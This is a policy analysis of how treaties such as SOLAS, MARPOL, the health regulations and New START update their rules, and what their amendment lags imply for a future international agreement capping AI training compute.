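The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets safety standards for ships. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it, a rule known as explicit acceptance. Governments adopted six amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

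Part of the problem was that an amendment needed more acceptances as more states joined. For example, a treaty might need only 15 ratifications to enter into force, but once it had 90 parties, an amendment would need 60 acceptances. Many governments presumably had no objection to an amendment but never got round to accepting it. Opposition is a less likely explanation, because in 1974 governments included all six amendments in a new version of the convention.

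Under the 1974 version, silence counts as acceptance of amendments to most of the annexes, which contain the technical rules. An amendment is considered accepted two years after the IMO sends it to governments, unless the IMO's safety committee sets a different period of at least one year. It fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting states have at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Governments have made many amendments, which now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

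This history is better evidence that the rule matters than the averages for environmental treaties are, because the rule changed while the subject stayed the same.

### From approval to entry into force

The IMO's main treaty on pollution is the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL. Its Annex VI covers air pollution and energy efficiency. Amendments start in the Marine Environment Protection Committee, which is open to all IMO members. The IMO describes the stages:

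1. The committee approves a draft. A simple majority of the members present and voting is enough, and approval binds nobody.
2. The draft circulates to governments.
3. The parties to the annex adopt the amendment, which takes two-thirds of those present and voting. Abstentions do not count.
4. The parties have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of them do so, or if the objecting states have at least half of the world's tonnage.
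5. If the amendment survives, it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

An amendment therefore becomes binding 16 months after adoption at the earliest. Annex VI has 108 parties, so 36 objections are enough to block an amendment, whatever the objectors' tonnage. Suppose 30 parties object, 40 write to accept, and 38 do not reply. Under tacit acceptance, the 38 count as accepting, so the amendment binds 78 parties as long as the 30 objectors have less than half the tonnage. Under explicit acceptance, the 38 would not count, and the amendment would fail with only 40 of the 72 acceptances it needs.

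The tonnage test protects states with large fleets. Shipowners register much of the world's fleet in a few countries, such as Liberia and Panama, so a handful of governments could block an amendment that most parties wanted.

### A price on emissions from ships

In 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from international shipping by around 2050. The Net-Zero Framework was their main plan for reaching it. The framework would become a new chapter of Annex VI, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*.

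The framework would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of shipping's emissions. It would limit the greenhouse gases a ship emits for each unit of energy it uses, and the limit would become stricter every year. A ship over the limit would have to make up the difference by using credits from cleaner ships or paying into a fund. The fund would help developing countries and reward ships that use very clean fuels. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) puts the expected revenue at $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

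The committee voted to approve the draft in April 2025. The United States was absent and many states abstained, so support was weaker than the result suggested, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a shipping industry association. Members planned to adopt the framework at an extraordinary session that October, which would have made it binding in 2027. Meanwhile, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

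### The attempt to require explicit acceptance

On 15 October 2025, the second day of the extraordinary session, the United States asked the committee to use explicit acceptance, which MARPOL also allows. Two-thirds of the parties would then have had to accept the amendment in writing. The United States and Saudi Arabia argued that a slower process suited such a divisive measure, according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. The United States also accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal". China had voted for the framework the day before but now appeared to prefer explicit acceptance.

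Most of the countries that spoke, including Denmark, Canada, Australia and Kenya, wanted to keep tacit acceptance. India called the existing procedure crucial, and Brazil said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". Supporters said they had designed the framework for tacit acceptance, that nobody had questioned this until then, and that switching to explicit acceptance could hamper future rules. The World Shipping Council, an industry body, expected delay and uncertainty "that might be measured in years or decades", during which companies would hold back from investing in cleaner ships.

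The dates in the draft were also a problem. The first obligations were due soon after the 16 months that tacit acceptance takes, so under explicit acceptance some of those dates might have passed before the amendment entered into force, if it ever did. BIMCO thought it unclear when such obligations would apply and could not rule out that some would be retroactive.

The American argument has some force, since counting silence as consent is easier to justify for a lifeboat standard than for a charge that raises billions of dollars a year. But the United States did not need explicit acceptance to stay out, because any party could object within ten months.

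However, an objection might have protected the United States less than it seems. Port authorities can inspect foreign ships, and the framework was meant to cover ships regardless of flag. American companies also send much of their cargo on foreign ships, whose owners would probably pass on the cost. To avoid these effects, the United States had to block the amendment for every country, which would have been much easier under explicit acceptance.

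The committee never voted on which procedure to use. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. Postponing the framework required only a simple majority, whereas adopting it would have required two-thirds, or 71 votes if the same 106 states had voted. Some of the 57 may have supported the framework but wanted more time, and the count does not show how many votes the American threats changed.

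### Whether the annex can contain a charge

Some states also argue that a mandatory charge does not belong in Annex VI. While members were drafting the framework, several objected that an economic measure went beyond the scope of MARPOL. *Conventional Fuels the Only Winner* (Lasek, 2026) reports, based on delegates' accounts, that by November 2026 several delegations had gone further and were arguing that any system with mandatory contributions fell outside the annex and needed a separate legal instrument.

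A separate treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, so the charge would lose the benefit of tacit acceptance. As Lasek points out, this argument gives a state a reason to object to the framework whatever figures the members set, including a lower charge.

Supporters can cite the IMO's legal division, which advised that MARPOL could contain the measure if its parties so decided. The IMO also says the charge is not a global carbon tax, because ships would pay only for emissions above a limit and the money would go to the fund, not to national treasuries. This does not settle the legal objection, because a payment can be mandatory without being a tax.

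Under the legal division's advice, the parties largely decide the scope of Annex VI, much as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention decide whether a change is technical. This makes the procedure flexible, but it gives a state in the minority a reason to resist the first broad use, because a majority that can put a charge on emissions in the annex might later add other charges.

### The second deferral

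The committee returned to the framework in spring 2026, and nearly 100 delegations spoke about it. They planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December, subject to the committee's confirmation, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). The United States had again proposed explicit acceptance, calling tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue" in a submission quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net Zero Framework after formal submission*. It also suggested that states end regional schemes for shipping emissions, such as the European Union's.

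Supporters may have been close to the majority they needed. At talks in September, 38 of the countries that spoke backed carbon pricing and 17 opposed it, according to Schuler. That is 69% support, just over two-thirds, but many governments had not spoken. A working group in late November ended without an agreed text. Most of the states that spoke there still backed the approved design, according to a summary by University College London in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

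The parties did not get to vote. On 30 November the committee extended its regular meeting to 4 December, the day reserved for the extraordinary session. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026), the IMO had circulated the amendments for adoption at the extraordinary session, not the regular meeting. The regular meeting ended on 4 December with the decision deferred for a second time.

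Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's Secretary-General, defended the lack of a vote, saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree on the guidelines and certification that the rules would need (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Supporters saw more danger in waiting. Tom Pickerell of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, warned that countries seeking consensus could settle for something less ambitious than they had already agreed (*Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said the country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

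The members did agree on an outline for a new text. The approved framework has two sets of emission limits, and a ship pays more if it misses both. The outline starts with one set that later splits into two, but it doesn't specify when or at what levels, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It would also let companies invest in projects to cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund. Saudi Arabia and Iraq were among the countries behind that idea.

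The text approved in April 2025 has no legal force, but the committee has not withdrawn it, and it is technically still under consideration, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026). But Dominguez expects talks in April 2027 to deal only with the new text.

Any substantive change has to circulate for six months before adoption, according to *The IMO Deferred the Price. It Didn't Defer the Paperwork* (Zafeiropoulos, 2026). If the committee approved a new text in April 2027, the parties could adopt it in October at the earliest, and it would become binding around February 2029. That fits the outline, in which the rules enter into force in 2029 and ships start complying in 2030. By February 2029, almost four years would have passed since the first approval, and tacit acceptance would account for only the last 16 months.

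### The 2024 amendments to the health regulations

The International Health Regulations, which have 196 parties, set out how states and the World Health Organization (WHO) should prepare for and respond to diseases that may spread across borders. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, adopts amendments. A state can then reject an amendment or make a reservation, which exempts it from part of the change. As under MARPOL, a state that stays silent is taken to have accepted the amendment, but under the Regulations an amendment still takes effect for the other parties no matter how many states reject it.

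After the Covid-19 pandemic, governments spent two years negotiating changes to the regulations. The Assembly adopted a package of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. They define a "pandemic emergency", a new level of alert, and set up a committee and a financing system. They are also meant to improve information sharing between countries.

The WHO's Director-General notified the parties of the amendments on 19 September 2024. They had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject them or make reservations, according to a government answer published by UK Parliament. The United Kingdom accepted all the amendments. They entered into force for most WHO members on 19 September 2025, fifteen and a half months after adoption.

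The United States rejected the amendments one day before the deadline. The US health department (HHS) said in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amendments would allow the WHO to order global lockdowns. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, objected that the amendments could intrude on the country's sovereign right to set its own health policy, according to The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*. The United States was already leaving the WHO, but its officials said the amendments would still bind it unless it rejected them.

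Italy also rejected the amendments. 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations* reports that Italy had strong reservations about their content. *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel*, by the American advocacy group C-Fam, reports that Israel rejected them too.

The claim about lockdowns is hard to support. The regulations define the WHO's recommendations to states as non-binding advice, and the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, said the amendments gave the WHO no new powers. A government can still hold the broader objection to outside influence on health policy, even if the WHO cannot order states to act.

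The American position had also changed with the government. C-Fam notes that the Biden administration had proposed amendments to the regulations. Donald Trump took office four months into the ten-month objection period, so his administration still had time to reject a package that its predecessor had supported. Under tacit acceptance, it had to reject the amendments before the deadline to stay out, whereas doing nothing would have been enough if they had required ratification.

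An AI agreement with a similar objection period would face the same risk whenever an election fell during that period. A shorter period would reduce the risk but give legislatures less time to examine each change.

### Routine changes and costly ones

The dispute over the Net-Zero Framework also delayed three other MARPOL amendments in the same package. One created an emission control area in the North-East Atlantic, where ships must use fuel with no more than 0.10% sulphur. The other two dealt with ships' engines and data reporting. BIMCO considered all three rather uncontroversial and called them "hostage" amendments.

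The committee adopted the control area in spring 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Adopts World’s Largest Emission Control Area and Other Issues at MPEC*. The table compares the control area's progress with the framework's.

| Stage | North-East Atlantic control area | Net-Zero Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Planned adoption | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Actual adoption | Spring 2026 | Not adopted |
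| End of objection period | About 1 March 2027 | Not begun |
| Entry into force | 1 September 2027 | 2029 at the earliest |

Cost alone does not explain the difference, since cleaner fuel is also expensive and the new area is large, running from Greenland to Portugal and up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Ships already had to follow similar rules in the Baltic, the North Sea and the Mediterranean, and the EU states and most of the other coastal states had asked for the new area. The framework, by contrast, would charge ships everywhere and create a large international fund, which MARPOL had never done.

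Tacit acceptance helps most when governments are willing to accept a change but slow to act on it, as they probably were with the SOLAS amendments of the 1960s. The governments in the Net-Zero Framework dispute were paying close attention, and they fought before adoption, when silence has no legal effect. Tacit acceptance may make adoption harder. A doubtful government can no longer make the "empty promise" of agreeing to an amendment and never ratifying it, so it has to object openly or try to stop the vote.

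The health amendments were also controversial, but their opponents could not block them after adoption and had less reason to try. A state that reports outbreaks promptly helps its neighbours even if the United States has rejected the new rules. But states that accept a limit on emissions or AI training may lose business or military advantage to those that stay out, so they care much more about who objects. Objections also create the separate problem of having two versions of a treaty.

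A change that looks routine can also have serious consequences. In November 2026, an IMO working group decided by 25 to 19 that suppliers of fossil fuels could use verified figures instead of standard ones for the emissions from producing their fuel. A supplier with an efficient refinery could then report lower emissions, and ships burning its fuel would pay less under a future charge. The decision concerns guidelines and not the treaty itself, so the parties will have no objection period. An AI agreement could have the same problem if a committee could change how developers count training compute, because a new counting method could loosen a cap as much as raising it would.

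Tacit acceptance would suit changes to an AI agreement's reporting forms and testing methods, as long as those changes did not also alter the agreement's limits. Lowering a compute cap would be more like adopting the Net-Zero Framework, because most of the burden would fall on the few states that train the largest models, and they would resist the change before it was adopted. Negotiators could avoid a fight over each new cap by scheduling the reductions in the original agreement, as the framework's drafters did with fuel limits for 2028 to 2035. States would then have to accept the reductions only once, but they would have to estimate years in advance how fast algorithms would improve.

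## What technical bodies may advise, propose and decide

Governments that wanted to schedule cuts to a compute cap years ahead would need an estimate of how fast algorithms will improve, and most could not produce one themselves. Treaties with procedures for updating their lists usually give this kind of work to a technical body. Some bodies only advise, while others recommend a change that states then vote on. Their members may be government delegates or, as Fitzmaurice notes in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty* (2023), people who act in their individual capacity.

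| Body | Power | Who chooses the members | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol assessment panels | Advise | Mainly the parties, who nominate experts | The parties |
| Scientific Advisory Board, Chemical Weapons Convention | Advise | The OPCW's Director-General, from states' nominees | The Director-General and the parties |
| Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, World Health Organization (WHO) | Recommend listings for a vote | WHO's Director-General | The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs |
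| Board of Governors, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Amend lists of what states must report | IAEA member states | No other body |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START | Change technical rules by agreement | The United States and Russia | Either government, by refusing to agree |

### Advice on ozone and chemical weapons

The Montreal Protocol has three panels, which cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the technology and cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. The Protocol requires an assessment at least every four years, so the panels report even if no government wants a change.

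Many members of the technology panel come from companies that make or use the chemicals. They know whether a substitute works and what it costs, but their employers may gain or lose from their assessment. Members must disclose their interests, and the parties can ignore the panel's advice.

Ignoring a new estimate is sometimes harmless. In 1995 the parties lowered the weight of methyl bromide to 0.6, following the scientific panel's latest assessment. The panel put the figure at about 0.4 in 1998, but the parties left the weight at 0.6, and by 2006 the panel's estimate had risen to about 0.5. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are also uncertain, so an AI agreement that changed its cap after every new study might have to reverse itself repeatedly.

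A more serious weakness is that the panels rely heavily on reports from governments and companies. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Researchers later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China.

In 2011, the chemical weapons board could not confirm the claims about Novichoks because its 25 members work mainly from published research and their own expertise, and cannot make a government hand over secrets. Even with better evidence, the board could not have put the agents on a schedule, because it advises the Director-General and cannot propose a listing.

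Technical advice can also lead states to change how they apply a treaty without amending it. CITES has looser trade rules for endangered animals "bred in captivity", but its text does not define the phrase. According to Fitzmaurice, the treaty's Animals Committee observed that governments interpreted the phrase differently, and the parties then adopted a detailed definition by resolution. She writes that such an interpretation is sometimes almost impossible to distinguish from an amendment.

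The parties to the tobacco control convention may take "decisions necessary to promote its effective implementation". The legal scholar Gruszczynski, cited by Fitzmaurice, argues that this general phrase does not let them create binding obligations, whereas the Montreal Protocol's explicit rule on adjustments lets its parties do so. An AI agreement that relied on a similar general phrase to update its thresholds would face the same objection.

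### Proposals that states vote on

Two UN treaties, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971, list the drugs that governments must control. A government or WHO can start the process of changing a list. WHO's expert committee then reviews evidence on the drug's harms and medical uses, including published studies and information from governments. WHO sends its recommendation to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, and the commission's 53 member states, elected by other UN members, decide whether to change the list.

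Under the 1961 convention, the commission can accept or refuse WHO's recommendation by a simple majority of those voting, but it cannot substitute a listing of its own. The 1971 convention makes WHO's assessment "determinative as to medical and scientific matters" but lets the commission also weigh economic, social, legal and other factors. Listing a substance under it requires the votes of two-thirds of all the commission's members, which is 36 votes. Under either treaty, a party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision.

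Cannabis shows how long states can take to act on advice. The 1961 convention listed it in Schedule IV, alongside heroin, as a particularly dangerous drug with little medical value. The committee first fully reviewed cannabis in 2018 and found that the listing did not fit the evidence. WHO sent its recommendations to the UN in January 2019. The commission postponed the vote twice, then removed cannabis from Schedule IV in December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. It adopted none of the other five recommendations on cannabis and related substances, and cannabis stayed in Schedule I, which requires strict controls.

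China proposed listing ketamine under the 1971 convention because people were misusing it. The committee advised against this because hospitals in poor countries rely on ketamine as an anaesthetic, and a listing might make it harder to get. In March 2015 the commission postponed its decision and asked for more information.

The 1961 rule might suit a compute cap, because states could only accept or refuse the figure an expert body proposed, not negotiate it up to whatever their own developers wanted. But a majority that found the figure slightly too strict would have to reject it and keep the old cap, which would be looser than the majority wanted.

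### The IAEA Board's unused power to decide

The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. In 1997, after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that give inspectors more information and wider access. Each state decides whether to conclude one. *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) reports that about three-quarters of the states with full IAEA safeguards had a protocol in force by 2023.

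The protocol has two annexes. Annex I lists 15 activities, such as making rotor tubes for uranium enrichment centrifuges, and states must describe the scale of each one every year. Annex II lists nuclear equipment and materials whose exports states must report every quarter. Analysts compare exporters' and importers' reports, and a mismatch can point to undeclared activity.

Under Article 16.b, the Board can amend either annex "upon the advice of an open-ended working group of experts". The amendment takes effect four months later. Mayhew explains in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2023) that it applies automatically to every protocol, so states never have different reporting duties. The article gives states no right to opt out. Only 35 states sit on the Board, so most states with a protocol would have had no vote.

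The negotiators disagreed about giving the Board so much power. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) reports that some governments wanted every state, or the IAEA's General Conference, to approve each change. Others thought this would be too cumbersome. Belgium proposed the expert group as a compromise. The group is "open-ended", meaning that any IAEA member can send an expert, even if it is not on the Board. The negotiators rejected a proposal to let IAEA staff choose the experts, so each expert would represent a government's views. The group would normally work by consensus, and the Board could reject or rewrite its advice.

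The original negotiators disagreed over whether the annexes should include tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons. They left it out, and their chair pointed out that the Board could add such items later. In the 26 years to 2023, nobody formally proposed amending the annexes, and the Board did not consider adding any such items.

The technology had changed in the meantime. Annex II came from the export list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls voluntarily. The group kept revising that list, adding ten items by 2019, among them neutron detectors and special valves for enrichment plants. Mayhew describes a study of 38 technologies that the annexes did not cover. One gap arose because Annex II deals mainly with an older process for reprocessing spent fuel, while some newer methods use electrorefiners. The entry on coolant pumps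 refers to the 1990s version of an American engineering standard.

Governments had one serious chance to start a review, in 2006, when the IAEA's staff suggested it to a committee that the Board had set up to strengthen safeguards. The committee could not agree on any recommendations. Mayhew partly blames the fact that it worked as a political process from the outset. Sevini and colleagues add that some governments may fear having to change their national laws, and that the staff and the member states would each prefer the other to act first.

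The procedure's long disuse has become an obstacle. Goodman and Stern write that people have come to see a procedure meant to be simple as "a significant hurdle". Mayhew recommends regular reviews, partly so that invoking Article 16.b does not become a political act. The Montreal Protocol's panels avoid this problem because they must report on a schedule, while the IAEA's expert group does not exist until the Board creates it.

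The Board failed to update these annexes even though they only determine what states report and do not ban or restrict any exports. An AI agreement's reporting threshold could go out of date in the same way, even though it would probably be less controversial than a cap. The agreement could reduce that risk by requiring the experts to review the threshold regularly, for example every six months, and the states to vote on the result.

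A more accurate list would not solve every problem, because states also leave out items they should already report. For example, Sevini and colleagues write that governments sometimes do not think they need to declare parts for larger plants.

### A joint commission of two rivals

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Each country could deploy up to 700 missiles and heavy bombers and up to 1,550 warheads. The treaty created the Bilateral Consultative Commission, in which delegations from the two governments met to settle problems. No independent expert or third state could break a tie.

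Under Article XV of New START, published as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, amendments to the treaty required ratification. But the Bilateral Consultative Commission could change the protocol, which contained the detailed rules on inspections and data, as long as the change did "not affect substantive rights or obligations". The State Department fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) explained that this protected the US Senate's role in approving treaties.

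The commission made eight numbered agreements, from the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) to the last in October 2017. Three of them used the power in Article XV:

- In October 2015 the two sides changed the timing of their annual discussion about sharing data from missile tests, so that it fell within the first 120 days of the year.
- In April 2017 they revised the list of American radiation detectors and agreed on how to seal the cases. If a detector turned out to measure anything other than neutrons, it had to leave the country.
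- In October 2017 they changed two reporting periods so that each side would give its figures as of 5 February 2018, the day the treaty's limits began to apply.

Each agreement took effect when the two commissioners signed it. Most of the other five relied on different powers, but they were just as technical. One from 2014 concerned the cover that the United States placed on the front of a Trident missile while Russian inspectors viewed it. American staff had to measure the cover's position twice, and the average had to be within three centimetres of an agreed figure.

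The commission could not change the limits. It also could not change the main counting rules, because the negotiators had put them in the treaty rather than the protocol. Under one of these rules, each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, even if it could carry several. Either side could ask the commission to consider a new kind of weapon, but the other side did not have to agree that the treaty covered it.

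An AI agreement would need a similar limit on changes to its counting rules. Suppose it capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP, and a joint commission decided that each low-precision operation would count as half. A developer could then use 2 × 10^25 low-precision operations and stay within the cap. Doubling the permitted run would affect a substantive obligation under New START's test, even though the decision would look like a technical correction. The commission could still change the format of reports or the equipment that inspectors carry.

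In September 1997, American and Russian delegates reached agreements on missile defences through an earlier commission, the Standing Consultative Commission, which belonged to a treaty limiting those defences. According to the US Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Russian parliament decided in 2000 that START II, a separate treaty on nuclear weapons, could enter into force only if the United States ratified the 1997 agreements. START II never entered into force. Rivals can negotiate important changes in a technical commission, but they may still need their parliaments to accept the result.

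New START's commission failed because Russia stopped attending. The two sides had planned to meet in Cairo in late November 2022 to discuss resuming inspections, but Russia postponed the meeting the day before, citing a decision "at the political level", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*. The protocol required a meeting within 45 days of the requested date, but Russia refused to set a new date because of American policy on the war in Ukraine. In February 2023 it announced it was suspending the treaty, and it rejected an American request for an emergency session the following month.

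This also stopped the exchange of missile test data. The two sides had to agree each year on how many launches to share data from, as they did in the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012), and they shared nothing if they made no decision. The treaty could have kept the previous year's number in force by default, although Russia might have ignored that rule too.

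Russia said it would keep to New START's main limits but stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department was confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but could not rule out that it had slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. Inspections and regular data would have reduced that uncertainty but not removed it.

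No new treaty has replaced New START. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's limits, but the United States declined, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun. A joint US-China commission on AI would have the same weakness, because either government could stop its work by staying away.

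### Who could supply the evidence on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The Secretary-General chose the candidates after an open call. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity.

The panel's task is to bring together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military field. Its annual report is meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so recommending a particular compute cap would probably go beyond its mandate. The panel has no right to examine a company's unreleased models. The American vote also suggests that the United States, which has the most advanced developers, might not accept the panel's findings.

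The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar purpose but began outside the UN. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contribute, and a panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations advises them. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in between, in October and November 2025, because a yearly report could not keep up with the field. The report's writers too rely mainly on public evidence, and their mandate gives them no access to unreleased models.

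National institutes can examine the technology more directly. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies how to make the models safer. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce. Since 2025 its mandate has emphasised national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, along with voluntary standards and the assessment of foreign models.

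Both institutes have tested models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. But the companies can limit how long the testers have and which versions they see, and a company that has not signed an agreement does not have to provide anything. Testing a model just before its release also reveals little about larger models still in training.

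Other governments may not trust the results. China would have little reason to accept a lower cap on an American institute's recommendation, particularly if the evidence was secret. The institutes also answer to governments that want their own AI companies to succeed.

An international body would therefore need better access than the UN panel has and more independence than a national institute. One draft AI agreement proposes a new Coalition Technical Body for this work. Such a body would need confidential data on training methods as well as access to models, because public research can lag well behind what companies know about their own algorithms. Developers would have to trust it with commercial secrets, and states would have to trust it with information of military value.

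## How fast the procedures are compared with AI progress

Even if a technical body could see everything developers do, its advice might be out of date before it became binding. How outdated the advice became would depend on the length of the update lag and how much AI improved during that time.

### How long updates take

The table counts each lag from the formal proposal to the day the change took effect.

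| Agreement | Shortest lag the rules allow | Observed case | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to binding effect | Observed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | About 6 months, or 12 with the usual notice period | New HCFC exemptions, adopted 2018 | At least 6 months | 7 months | At least 13 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 3 months, or 12 if everyone takes all the time allowed | Novichok listing, proposed 2018 | 407 days | 193 days | 600 days |
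| Wassenaar Arrangement | No set minimum | Changes of December 2025, as applied in the EU | About 9 months | 11.5 months | About 20 months |
| Shipping (MARPOL) | 22 months | North-East Atlantic control area | About 12 months | 16 months | About 28 months |

The Montreal row includes the 42 days the depositary took to notify the parties, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). The Wassenaar row assumes that a government made its proposal in March. The shipping row assumes that governments received the draft six months before its planned adoption in October 2025.

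Two of these cases were unusually slow because Russia objected to the Novichok listing and the dispute over the Net-Zero Framework held up the control area. But the HCFC exemptions were uncontroversial and still took over a year, so an AI agreement using a similar procedure would probably face a lag of at least about 12 months in normal use.

Expert assessment accounts for little of the delay. In the Novichok case, the Director-General's evaluation took 59 of the 600 days. The Montreal Protocol's panels report before anyone makes a proposal, so their work does not count towards the delay. However, a government that waits for the next four-yearly assessment may lose more time than the procedure takes.

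Political agreement took much longer, at 348 days for the Novichok listing. In the Wassenaar and shipping cases, the longest stage came after adoption, when governments wrote national rules or had time to object. The table also leaves out some national delays for the treaties, because a state can be bound before it changes its own law.

An AI agreement could probably have a shorter wait between the adoption of an amendment and its entry into force. Shipowners may need years to order cleaner ships, but a company can decide fairly quickly not to start a training run. Runs already under way would need a transitional rule, and legislatures would still want time to examine the amendment.

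### What the measures of AI progress count

A cap on training compute loosens at a rate that depends on *g*, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months, so *g* is about 3 or 4.

More recent estimates are higher and much less certain. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts *g* at around 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025, depending on how the data are combined. It forecasts about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

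The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The best-known estimate of 3 uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large, general body of data. MIRI's figure includes later refinements and tracks the models that match an existing capability with the least compute. Developers can reduce the compute needed partly through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Under a cap, developers could still distil existing models, but nobody would be training larger ones to distil, so *g* might fall.

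A cap might also slow efficiency gains by keeping training runs small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend heavily on scale. It compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Some of the progress that other studies measured may therefore have come from training ever larger models, which a cap would prevent. For runs of 10^23 FLOP, the results imply a *g* of only about 2.2, but this is a very long extrapolation because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

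The price of using AI has fallen faster than most of these estimates. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest model that could reach each score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest for new capabilities, about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

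This is the cost of running a finished model, and cheaper chips and competition between companies also reduce it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to remove both effects from its price data and estimated that efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 a year. If *g* is 3 but negotiators use 13, they would cut a training cap to a thirteenth of its level after a year, when cutting it to a third would have been enough. The price is more useful for judging how quickly people will be able to afford a dangerous capability once a model has it.

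METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This figure compares two rates of improvement, so it does not mean that the models became twice as capable or that *g* is 2.

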